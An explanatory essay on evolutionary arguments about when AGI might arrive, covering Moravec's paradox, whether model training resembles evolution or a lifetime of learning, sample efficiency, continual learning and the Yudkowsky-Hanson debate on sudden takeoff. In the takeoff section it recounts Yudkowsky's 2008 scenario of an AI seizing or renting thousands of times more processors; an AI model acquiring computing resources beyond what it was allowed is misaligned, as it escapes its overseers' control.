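LeCun is sure that machines will eventually match people in every domain. He told the audience at Brown that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. He has a stake in the dispute, since investors have put more than a billion dollars into AMI Labs, the company he started to build world models.

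### The order in which machines learned

If Moravec's explanation is right, machines should master recently evolved skills before older ones. The record up to October 2026 only partly fits this prediction.

| Skill | Age of the skill, or of the abilities it mainly uses | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Thousands of years | Far better than people since the 1950s |
| Chess | About 1,500 years | Grandmaster level by about 1990 |
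| Writing | 5,000 years | Fluent since about 2020 |
| Competition mathematics | Centuries | Gold-medal standard in 2025 |
| Finding objects in photographs | Hundreds of millions of years | Matched people in the 2010s |
| Driving | Hundreds of millions of years | Driverless in selected areas |
| Household chores | Tens of millions of years | No robot that can do them in any home |

Mathematics fits this pattern best. No other animal can do competition-level mathematics, but language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Competition problems have since become too easy to distinguish the best models, so developers now test them on open problems.

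Training robots to iron or load a dishwasher safely has so far been difficult and expensive, according to tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*, which draws on BBC reporting. In August 2026 Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, told the World Robot Conference that the biggest bottleneck was poor generalisation, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). A robot that generalises poorly may fold one shirt well but fail with another shirt or on another table. A video of a robot doing a chore is therefore weak evidence unless we know whether it had practised with those objects in that room and whether a person was controlling it remotely.

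Factories have used robots for decades, but mostly by removing the need for the old skills. When every car body arrives in the same place and position, a welding robot can repeat one movement with very little perception. Moravec estimated that the computers in the best robots of 1991, which already painted and welded cars, were just powerful enough to simulate an insect's nervous system.

Driving is harder to classify. LeCun says that nobody has built a Level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. AI as Normal Technology says that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers. Both can be right, because today's driverless taxis work only in areas and conditions their operators have chosen. Progress was slow, since Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, but a car that drives safely through a busy city has some competence in the physical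 world.

Finding objects in photographs does not fit the idea that skills that evolved long ago are the hardest for machines. Animals have been recognising objects by sight for hundreds of millions of years, and vision was once a standard example of Moravec's paradox. Then, around 2012, researchers began training large neural networks on graphics chips, and performance rose sharply. Machines could recognise a cat in a photograph years before they could write a decent essay. Models can now also operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and moving the pointer, which uses skills that seem old in a very recent setting.

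### Epoch AI's version

Some of these exceptions disappear if a skill's difficulty depends on more than its age. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, Epoch AI, 2024) proposes that a skill is hard to reproduce if it is old and doing it better greatly improved survival or reproduction. Basic communication is old, but computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil suggests that selection did little to improve communication until human culture took off, because being good at it is of little use when everyone else is bad at it.

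He also estimates that leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data. If they still do worse than the brain at some task, the brain must have better methods for it, and he expects the brain's best methods to be the ones that natural selection has shaped for longest.

Erdil suggests measuring how much evolution has selected for a skill by how much people differ in it. Long, strong selection leaves nearly everyone good at a skill, as with walking. If the best people are far better than the average after equal training, selection for the skill has probably been weaker or shorter, and machines should master it sooner. He therefore expected early automation of software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and the reasoning parts of mathematics and science. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be among the later jobs to be automated.

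Nearly two years later, the contrast Erdil drew between plumbing and mathematics or software looks right. But models were already improving quickly at mathematics and programming when he wrote, so this was not a demanding test. His forecast also took data into account, since he expected software to be automated early partly because programmers had published so much code. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), he adds the cost of getting reward signals, meaning feedback on whether an answer was good. A forecaster who ignored evolution and looked only at data and feedback would have made much the same predictions.

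### Is the paradox real?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would have to compare how hard each task in a fair sample is for people and for machines. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. We then couldn't use a task's difficulty for people to predict its difficulty for machines. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. If we leave out those 200 tasks, all of the remaining 200 fit the paradox.

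The Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) reports the conclusion that the paradox reflects the values of AI technologists more than the facts. The title of a forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, similarly attributes the paradox to the habit of judging by whatever examples come to mind most easily.

This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, but it weakens the argument about AGI less. A machine does not have to predict stock prices to match people, because people can't do it either. The argument about AGI depends on whether the tasks that people can do and machines still can't are mostly evolutionarily old. That list is also subject to selection bias, because tasks are removed as machines learn them, as vision was. Anyone who looks only at the remaining tasks will therefore keep finding that machines have trouble with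 them.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks in a tiny world with fixed rules. These programs broke down on real problems, where reasoning depends on common sense. Narayanan considers open-ended reasoning in law and scientific research still unsolved, even though both are recent in evolutionary terms. He suggests that the obstacle may be a lack of verifiers. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn at once who won each, but nobody can immediately and accurately grade millions of legal arguments for it.

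### Old skills or poor data?

Differences in data and feedback between skills would produce most of the same pattern as differences in evolutionary age. People have written an enormous amount of text, and a computer can run a program or check a formal proof in moments. Nobody has kept a comparable record of the forces in a hand as it opens a jar. To find out which explanation is better, we need to look at old skills with good data and recent skills with poor feedback.

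Object recognition is an old skill, but researchers had millions of labelled photographs, and machines learned it early. Legal argument is a recent skill with slow and disputed feedback, and machines have found it harder than chess or mathematics. Walking is as old as the first land animals, but robots can now walk over rough ground because developers train them in simulation, where they can fall thousands of times without breaking. Handling cloth or food is much harder to simulate, and robots are still bad at it. In all these cases, the available data and feedback predict machines' progress better than the age of the skill does.

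Hardware probably explains less. Robot hands have a poorer sense of touch than ours, and motors and batteries are heavy. But developers often collect training data by having a person control a robot remotely. If the person can load a dishwasher that way, the robot's body is good enough for that task and the robot lacks control. Wang's view that generalisation is the main bottleneck also suggests that the problem is mostly software.

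Scarce data is also only part of the explanation. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would record 16,000 hours of experience in one day, as much as a child gets in four years. The child's experience is more varied and includes deliberate experiments, such as a baby repeatedly throwing toys off a high chair. Even so, robots evidently learn much less from each hour. Some of the child's advantage may come from what natural selection built into the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Robots lack this inheritance, which could be part of why they need so much data.

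If robots mainly need better simulations or a way to learn from ordinary video, they could improve as suddenly as computer vision did around 2012. If they need many separate mechanisms that evolution built one at a time, progress will probably be slower. We can't tell which is true from how long ago perception and movement evolved.

### Would AGI need the old skills?

A machine does not have to be able to iron shirts to do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. People born without the use of their limbs can do most cognitive work, although they inherit brains that evolved to control a body. If AGI only has to do cognitive work, the slow progress of household robots is much weaker evidence for a long timeline.

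Moravec thought that human reasoning depends on older skills, and Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that can be learned without them. But Moravec also thought that machines could do some things without those older skills. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he says that people calculate with abilities that evolved for other purposes, recognising written symbols as their ancestors recognised berries and moving pencils as their ancestors moved hunting sticks. He argues that a calculator does arithmetic better than we do because it lacks the rest of our mental life, just as ripples are much easier to make in a shallow pan than on a deep, turbulent pool.

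The question is how much cognitive work is like arithmetic. Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn from experience what happens in the physical world. According to DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*, LeCun accepts that language models are very good at programming and mathematics but thinks they solve only well-defined, predictable problems. His example is a pen balanced on its tip. A child knows that it will fall but not which way, while LeCun expects a language model to choose one direction and probably get it wrong. The example is a poor one, because current models can explain that the direction is unpredictable. An engineer judging from a drawing whether a part will crack needs more than such general knowledge, but she does not need to be able to make the part.

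Learning on the job is probably the old ability that matters most for cognitive work. Patel points out that every mammal keeps learning throughout its life and today's models do not, although the models can do mathematics that almost no animal can. A new employee makes mistakes, remembers them and is much more useful after six months. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it has to rely on notes and the text in its context window. This may be one reason people still have to step in during long projects. If developers cannot find a substitute for this kind of learning, the argument from old skills will apply even to a purely cognitive definition of AGI.

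Forecasters whose definition of AGI includes physical work should expect it to arrive later. The delay might be short, because a machine that could do nearly all cognitive work could also do much of the research needed to build better robots.

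## Does training a model resemble evolution or a lifetime of learning?

Robots may learn slowly because they have had too little experience, or because they lack what evolution gave animals. To tell which, we need to know whether training a model is more like growing up or more like evolution, and the other evolutionary arguments depend on the same question. If training is like growing up, the relevant amount of computation is what a brain performs by adulthood, which Cotra estimates at about 10^24 FLOP. If it is like evolution, the relevant amount is her evolution anchor, which is 17 orders of magnitude larger.

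Writers use three mappings between biology and machine learning:

| Mapping | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a lifetime | Distance to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | Training | Learning within a conversation | Very far if training has to repeat much of evolution's search, but near if models already learn well within a conversation |
| Training as a lifetime | The work of researchers | Training | Depends on when researchers find a good enough learning algorithm, after which one training run might be enough |
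| A mixture | Research and part of training | The rest of training, and learning within a conversation | Somewhere in between, with no biological quantity to fix it |

Training can be compared to evolution because both can produce something that learns. Natural selection changed genomes until they built brains that learn from experience. Pretraining changes a network's parameters until the network can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its input text, an ability researchers call in-context learning. Training can also be compared to a lifetime of learning, because a network begins with random parameters and a learning algorithm that people designed, much as a child begins with little knowledge and an inherited way of learning. Quintin Pope relies on this second comparison when he argues that the sudden rise of humans is a poor guide to AI.

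Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in a 2025 interview that pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution, since it gives a model a starting point from which it can learn by trial and error. But unlike evolution, he said, pretraining works by imitating text and fills the model with facts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in 2026 that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and the learning people do during their lives, and that in-context learning falls between people's long-term and short-term learning. If he is right, a forecaster can't simply take a number from one biological stage and apply it to training.

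A comparison between AI and human evolution can also be accurate in only some respects. The amount of computation evolution used describes the outer search, the number of neurons in a brain describes the inner learner, and the spread of humans across the planet is an effect those learners had. A model could match a brain in size even if nobody had run a search like evolution to find it, and its effect on the world might still be very different from ours.

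### Byrnes's case for training as a lifetime

Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI built on the brain's principles might work, gave the most detailed argument that training resembles a lifetime of learning in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares natural selection to the engineers who write the training code, the genome to that code, childhood to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model.

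Byrnes defines the view he rejects by three conditions. An automated outer search finds the inner learner. The search does most of the design, so programmers don't know how the learner works. And the learner is the AGI by itself, able to master new subjects without further help from the search. He accepts that developers might build an AGI that meets two of these conditions, but he doesn't expect them to build one that meets all three. His main reasons are:

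1. Engineers usually copy nature by working out how something functions. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed aeroplanes.
2. Automated search is best at finding programs that are cheap to run and extremely complicated. A program that labels photographs can run thousands of times a second, and it has to capture the shapes and colours of everything it recognises. Learning algorithms are the opposite. They can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, but they use a few simple principles that people can work out.
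3. To test a new learning algorithm, a search would have to let it learn about the world from the beginning. If each test took months, programmers would study the results and fix the algorithm themselves instead of waiting for the search.
4. A search could avoid these delays by producing a model that already knows a great deal and can also go on learning. But developers would then have to solve the same problem twice. The training algorithm has to build up an understanding of the world in the model's parameters, and the trained model has to do the same by a different method.
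5. A learner hidden inside a neural network would run inefficiently. If it needed to sort a list, it would have to do so by multiplying large tables of numbers. A programmer who knew that it needed sorting could write ordinary code, which Byrnes thinks might be orders of magnitude faster.

The fourth reason matters most for language models, and Byrnes says that it is probably the weakest part of his analysis by cases.

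Several commenters objected that Byrnes underrates search. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that use ever more computation have repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge. One commenter cited a 2021 experiment by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an automated search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method invented decades earlier. Byrnes replied that the search chose among at most 2^104 possibilities, so it contributed no more than 104 bits, or 13 bytes. People had written the rest of the program and had deliberately included existing methods among the possibilities. He also thinks Sutton's lesson favours writing general learning algorithms, which is what the inventors of the transformer did.

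Another commenter thought the slow progress of automated search was only modest evidence against it. He thought it might mean that a search for AGI needs 10^33 operations instead of 10^28. Those five extra orders of magnitude would take about five years at growth of 10.7 times a year, or about nine years at 3.6 times, the two rates discussed for Cotra's anchors. He also expected a hidden learner to be less than ten times slower, since developers can choose a network design that suits their chips.

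In-context learning is the best counterexample to Byrnes's claim that people invent all useful learning algorithms. Nobody programmed it into GPT-3, which acquired it while learning to predict text. Byrnes doesn't think it is the kind of learning AGI needs, because he doubts that a model can use it to build new ideas on other new ideas without limit.

### The linguists' case for training as evolution

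Some researchers have claimed that language models refute Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with principles of grammar, since models learn grammar without them. *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) replies that models evolve and are not taught, so their success is no evidence of how children acquire language.

One of their examples is a Dutch rule that no parent teaches. Speakers can shorten "dat is goed" ("that is good") to "da's goed", but they can't shorten "dat is" at the end of "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"). On their account, a model can learn this restriction because parameter settings that break it make worse predictions and are replaced by settings that follow it. In this comparison with evolution, the text is the environment and prediction error is the selection pressure.

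They also argue that a person reading without a break would need 2,855 years to get through GPT-3's training text, which they consider close to an evolutionary timescale. They got this figure from ChatGPT, but it is about right if each of the 300 billion tokens counts as a word and the person reads 200 words a minute. However, 2,855 years is only 114 human generations. They also claim that models go through more generations of selection than life on Earth has, but this isn't true of GPT-3. OpenAI trained it on batches of up to 3.2 million tokens, so the training program adjusted its parameters only about 100,000 times. Our ancestors have gone through more than twice as many generations since the split from chimpanzees.

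The adjustments also differ from mutations, which arise whether or not they are useful. The training program calculates each change to reduce the error, usually in a single model. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro themselves call the network's architecture a "digital genome" because it limits what training can find. Training doesn't alter the architecture, so by that description a model in training is more like a growing child with a fixed genome, which is the comparison Byrnes makes.

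Their essay makes the testable prediction that a trained model should quickly learn a human language it has never seen, but have trouble with an invented language that breaks rules all human languages share. This result would show that training had given the model something that functions like an inborn grammar, but not that the model had acquired it through a process like evolution, since a person who had studied fifty languages would probably also find another human language easier to learn than the invented one.

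### The genomic bottleneck

The mappings can also be compared by how much information each process passes on. These figures are approximate:

| Quantity | Amount | Size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Words a child hears by about 13 | Up to 100 million | 600 million |
| Human genome | 3 billion letters | 750 million |
| GPT-3's parameters | 175 billion | 350 billion |
| Text used to train GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens | 1.2 trillion |
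| A list of every connection in a human brain | 100 trillion synapses | 450 trillion |

The genome figure is Cotra's. The figure for children comes from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. The sizes are based on six bytes per word, four per token and two per parameter. Specifying one of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so listing where 10^14 synapses lead would take 3.6 × 10^15 bits.

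That list would be 600,000 times the size of the genome, so the genome can't contain it. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome can encode general rules, such as which types of neuron should connect, and a developing brain can apply one rule to millions of cells. Such rules are enough for instincts like a spider's ability to build a web. But the genome has no room for the streets of a town or the vocabulary of a language. If a species benefits from knowing such details, it has to evolve the ability to learn them.

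Byrnes used the same comparison to argue that people learn almost all their knowledge during their lives. After a reader objected, he added that the number of synapses does not measure stored information, since 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store none. The factor of 600,000 is therefore an upper limit. His conclusion is still sound, because a genome fixed at conception cannot contain what a person later learns about her friends or her job.

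If training resembles evolution, a model's parameters correspond to the genome, but GPT-3's parameters take up nearly 500 times as much space. A model can therefore store much of its training text. Evolution could not store a biology textbook in the genome, so it could only produce an animal able to learn biology. A developer who rewards correct answers about biology may just get a model with those answers already stored. Byrnes considers this a serious obstacle to training a model that keeps learning, because starting with more knowledge makes almost any learning task easier.

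Karpathy suggests that developers should look for ways to remove much of a model's memorised knowledge and keep its methods of thinking. Models that follow the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter are already under more pressure to generalise than GPT-3 was. They are trained on about 80 bytes of text for every 2 bytes they can store, compared with about 7 bytes for GPT-3.

Byrnes instead matches the genome to the training code. The core of a transformer takes only a few hundred lines, and the genome is far larger. But the genome also contains instructions for building livers and immune systems, so we can't tell from its size alone whether researchers still have much to add or whether most of the difference is irrelevant to intelligence.

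### Why people learn from so little

The table also shows how much more language a model needs than a person does. GPT-3 was trained on over 2,000 times as many words as a child hears by 13. Even if a person takes in 6 billion tokens by the age of 30, a much more generous estimate, GPT-3 was trained on 50 times as much. People have much higher sample efficiency, which means they learn much more from a given amount of data.

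One explanation is that people start with useful assumptions, or priors, that evolution supplied. An infant who expects objects to keep existing when out of sight has less to learn about hidden toys. *HYBRID DIALECTIC* describes a talk in which a researcher named Liu concluded that evolution had already encoded so much about the world in animals' genes and brains that learning during a lifetime is relatively trivial. If so, comparing a child with an untrained network is unfair, because pretraining has to supply what the child inherited.

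Sutskever disputed this in a 2025 interview with Patel. He accepts that evolution may have helped people a great deal with seeing, hearing and moving, which their ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years. But nobody's ancestors were selected for mathematics or programming, and people learn these from little data too. He infers that people have a better general way of learning, which AI researchers could in principle reproduce.

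People may use older abilities, such as judging quantities and distances, to learn mathematics. They also invented mathematics and programming for human learners, and teachers have had centuries to replace notation that confused students. A subject can therefore suit the brain even though the brain did not evolve for it. This weakens Sutskever's argument, although someone would still have to show that these advantages explain most of the difference.

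A student who starts programming at 18 already has 18 years of experience, so it is fairer to compare her with a pretrained model. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, models can pick up a new notation or coding convention from a few examples in their context, often about as efficiently as people. Compared this way, the gap in learning efficiency is much smaller for short tasks, though the student, unlike the model, still remembers the next day what she learned.

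The genomic bottleneck suggests that both sides could be partly right. A general learning principle takes up little space in a genome, so evolution could pass it on. If people's advantage comes from one such principle, researchers might find it at any time, and models could then improve abruptly. But researchers will probably have to replace thousands of separate adaptations one by one if those are the source of the advantage. The genome's 750 million bytes limit the total size of these adaptations but leave room for a great many.

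Byrnes proposes two mechanisms. In the first, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, memorises an event that happened once and replays it later, so that the rest of the brain can gradually work it into general knowledge. In the second, the brain looks for an explanation for what it perceives. A person can test such explanations in her head and so learn something new while staring into space.

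A commenter asked why researchers should suddenly achieve this sample efficiency after years of slow progress. Without it, he thought, transformative AI might need more than 10^30 FLOP, which he considered plausible by 2041 but unlikely by 2031. Computation and algorithms have since improved quickly. At Epoch AI's rate of 10.7 times a year, developers would reach 10^30 effective FLOP in about 2027. Poor sample efficiency has therefore delayed progress less than he expected in fields with plenty of data. More computation helps less where data are scarce, as with a rare disease or a single company.

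### Learning after release

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving for as long as it exists. Patel finds this ability missing from today's models. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, many researchers think its absence is a large obstacle to general-purpose AI, and perhaps the largest.

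Developers cannot simply leave training switched on, because a network that trains only on something new tends to lose older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The brain avoids much of this because the hippocampus stores new memories in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly. Researchers are making progress on forgetting in networks, and Liu's group reports that its method can reach the theoretical upper limit on performance.

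A model currently has two kinds of memory, its parameters and its context, and Karpathy has calculated how much space each provides per token. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so the parameters have room for only about 0.07 bits per training token. Each token in the context takes up about 320 kilobytes of temporary memory, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the parameters to a hazy recollection of something read long ago and the context to what a person has in mind now.

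A context of 128,000 tokens can hold a 300-page book, but the model's parameters retain nothing from a conversation after it ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. If training is like evolution, each conversation is like a short life whose learning is lost at the end, whereas if training is like a lifetime of learning, that learning stops when developers release the model.

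Notes are a partial substitute. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that they will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using them. Some models still use notes badly. Kimi K2.5, for example, tends to treat notes at the start of its context as important even when they are irrelevant to the task.

Byrnes doubts that notes can ever be enough. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines developers removing all linear algebra (the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices) from a model's training data, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts the model would fail at difficult questions that go beyond the books.

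Byrnes's reason is that a network passes its context through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and GPT-3 had 96. The later concepts of linear algebra build on the earlier ones, so for every token the model would have to work through the whole chain again from unfamiliar words, in a limited number of steps. It could write notes, but it would have to interpret those from scratch too. A student would need weeks, but her brain would change as she studied, and sentences that were once gibberish would become easy. If she could send her notes back to herself at the start of the course, he says, they wouldn't help much.

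A commenter replied that writing removes the limit on the number of steps, because the model can write down a conclusion from its last layer and process it again starting at the first. Developers could reward a model for writing explanations it can use, trying several and noticing when one fails. He also doubted that a model would need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research, since it already knows the relevant fields.

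Nobody has run the experiment, but a model trained without linear algebra would probably make some progress, since multiplying matrices takes only ordinary arithmetic. The important question is how many new concepts it could build on one another before its notes stopped helping. Byrnes points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, that models do worst on large, unusual private programs, and that mathematicians have not seen them produce useful new conceptual frameworks. These observations fit his view, but also the weaker claim that models can learn such things in context, though inefficiently. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 may provide a better test if mathematicians find that some introduce new concepts and others build on them.

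Byrnes's argument does not apply to a system that changes its parameters as it works. Another commenter cited a method that Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to the model's parameters. Byrnes does not think this method is real continual learning, but it shows that developers can connect the two kinds of memory.

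### How long might a new method take?

Even if Byrnes is right about language models, AGI may not be far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander argues that the need for a new approach doesn't mean AGI is too distant to worry about, though he doesn't discuss Byrnes or continual learning.

Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Suppose the last breakthrough came *A* years ago, and we are equally likely to be at any point between it and the next one. The chance that the next one comes within *t* years is then *t*/(*A* + *t*). He gives the 25 and 50 percent figures for the transformer and for deep learning, and the rest of the table is calculated with the same formula.

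| A breakthrough as large as | Year of the last one | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 2017 | 2029 | 2035 | 2107 |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 2031 | 2042 | 2170 |

The formula's only input about AI is a date, and its answer depends heavily on which date we choose. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer network of 1967 and the longer reasoning of 2024. If AGI needs an advance as large as the multi-layer network, the even-odds date is 2085, but if it needs only something like longer reasoning, the date is 2028. The next breakthrough might also solve some other problem without improving continual learning.

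Alexander has better reasons for expecting a short delay. The number of AI researchers has grown very quickly, which may make up for discoveries getting harder. He attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up, and companies now have the computers to train a new kind of model at full size almost at once. He also expects companies to test alternatives seriously only when language models stop improving, so the lack of a successor today is weak evidence that one is hard to find.

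Byrnes and Alexander can both be right. Byrnes expects people to invent better learning algorithms, as they invented the transformer. In his analogy, those inventors play the role of natural selection. But they can understand what they are changing and test an idea in weeks, so the time natural selection took is a poor guide to how long they will need.

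## Does the rapid rise of humans mean that AGI could arrive with little warning?

A better learning method might improve AI gradually or almost at once. The difference matters for timelines because most forecasters estimate when models will match people by extrapolating from how capable models are and how fast they are improving. This works if ability rises in step with what developers add, such as computation or better algorithms, but not if general intelligence has a threshold at which a small further improvement produces an enormous gain in what a system can do. Models just below the threshold could perform much like models far below it, so forecasters could learn little from that performance about whether AGI was one year away or twenty.

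Humans are the usual example of a rapid rise that came with little warning. People 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but lived by hunting and gathering. Someone judging them by what they had built would have had little reason to expect cities or spacecraft.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, a process nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts.

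In *Hard takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains have broadly similar anatomy and that the species share about 95 percent of their DNA, yet humans are vastly more powerful. He thought this "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, but only lightly, because several million years is long enough for many complex adaptations and the difference might be their combined effect. Evolution also could not have added one missing part to a brain that was useless without it, since every ancestor's brain had to work. He suggested that the decisive change might have been a brain better able to control itself, or a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity. If it was motivation, he would not expect a similar jump in AI.

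Yudkowsky's other argument from biology was about hardware. Natural selection took about five million years to enlarge the hominin brain fivefold, and he saw no sign of diminishing returns. He argued that an AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, so its abilities could rise suddenly even if intelligence had no threshold. But he was imagining a program that started on a thousand processors and took over or rented many more. Developers now train the best models on some of the world's largest computer clusters, which leaves much less room for a sudden expansion of that size.

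Yudkowsky also wrote a dialogue, *Surprised by Brains* (2008), between two observers who have never seen intelligence. The sceptic says that chimpanzees, which share 95 percent of their genome with hominins, should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The believer offers several reasons why they might fall far behind, including a threshold and learning that compounds, but cannot say which is right. Yudkowsky agreed with a reader who called the dialogue a surface analogy. He meant it to show how surprising intelligence would have seemed beforehand. This suggests that a sudden change is conceivable, but not that it is likely.

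In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson replies that humans did cross a threshold, but that it was cultural. He argues that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. Humans had language, which made their knowledge more precise and easier to pass on, and they had more use for that knowledge because their hands were free and they ranged widely. Chimpanzees had too little of this support. Hanson concludes that no big advance in brain architecture is needed to explain why humans came to dominate.

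A small calculation shows how culture could have a threshold even if brains improved smoothly. Suppose that in each generation a group keeps a fraction *p* of its skills, invents one new skill from scratch, and invents another 0.08 for every skill it already has, because old skills suggest new ones. If it has *S* skills now, the next generation will have

(*p* + 0.08)*S* + 1

| Skills kept in each generation | What happens to the number of skills |
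|---|---|
| 90% | Levels off at 50 |
| 91% | Levels off at 100 |
| 92% | Grows by one skill per generation |
| 93% | Eventually doubles about every 70 generations |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Someone measuring how accurately people copied one another would see steady improvement, while someone counting skills would see a long plateau and then unlimited growth. Yudkowsky used the same mathematics when he compared self-improving AI to a pile of uranium, in which the same reactions die out or sustain themselves depending on how much uranium there is. The two men therefore disagreed more about whether an individual mind has such a threshold than about whether thresholds exist.

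Where the threshold lies matters because language models already learn from the culture people have accumulated. If human power came from crossing a threshold in culture, AI does not have to cross it again from the beginning. If human power came from a better brain, developers may still need to make a comparable discovery, and a model that used it could immediately learn from the whole written record. That model might then rise faster than we did, since our ancestors had to create that knowledge first.

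In a comment quoted in *How is this not a surface analogy?*, Hanson also gives a reason why chimpanzees fell so far behind. Useful genes could not pass from humans to chimpanzees, whereas people can copy other people's inventions. If AI developers can copy one another too, one company's discovery is less likely to leave everyone else behind. But a discovery that spreads quickly can still arrive without warning.

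In *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), he treats the arrival of humans, farming and industry as three accelerations in growth of similar size. He writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that the farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast as the population before farming. This makes the rise of humans less exceptional, but it gives little reason to expect a long warning. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, and an acceleration as large as the one he attributes to farming would shorten that to about a month.

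In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson attributes language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain, but says that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view. Comparative anatomy has so far produced several candidates for such differences but no clear case.

### What evolution was selecting for

In 2018 Paul Christiano gave a different explanation for the sudden rise of humans. Natural selection favoured whatever helped individuals reproduce, and for most of history that had little to do with building technology or passing on knowledge. Chimpanzees are therefore poor at both, although they might have been much better if they had been selected for those skills. When the skills became useful to our ancestors, progress looked abrupt because there had been so little selection for them before.

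AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness throughout. A model that is mediocre at research is worth something, so somebody will build one before anyone builds an excellent one. Christiano therefore expected people to see AIs that are mediocre at research before they see good ones, which would give them some warning. He still expected much faster progress than most people did, and his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether that progress would be continuous.

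Christiano argues that selection need not have favoured culture, even though culture is extremely good for reproduction, as the eight billion people alive today show. His reasoning is that selection has no foresight and acts mainly on individuals, who may gain very little from teaching others even when the group gains a great deal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who defends Christiano, compares this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra. The student learns algebra unusually fast because of earlier practice with physics, so a graph of their skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, while a graph of their skill at physics would not.

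The most detailed criticism is Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture, and gives a rough probability to each being the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful until an animal is already good at other things | 40% | A sudden rise is plausible even if developers always select for usefulness |
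| Culture would have been useful earlier, but selection missed it | 45% | Progress should be smoother if developers don't make the same mistake |
| The skills behind culture are complex and depend on other skills | 15% | Some abilities may arrive quickly once their prerequisites are in place |

For the first explanation, he cites Lewis and Laland's work on how accurately learners copy. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, a chain of learners lasts ten steps on average before someone fails. At 95 percent, it lasts twenty. A small improvement in copying can therefore make culture much more useful. One commenter objected that skills differ in difficulty, so accuracy might improve first for catching fish and much later for building houses. The number of skills people could pass on would then grow smoothly. Ngo accepted the point but added that accuracy probably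 matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

Ngo's other criticism is that developers can also overlook things. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons* (1969). If computers improve in the meantime, correcting an oversight like this has a larger effect, because developers can apply the neglected idea on a much greater scale. For example, the neural networks that suddenly did so well at computer vision around 2012 used methods that were already decades old.

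Developers may also be unable to select for exactly what they want. They cannot easily score a model on whether it will make important discoveries over the next ten years, so they train it on tasks they can measure and hope the skills carry over. Pretraining rewards predicting text, and in-context learning came as a by-product. An important ability could arrive the same way, before anyone thinks to test for it.

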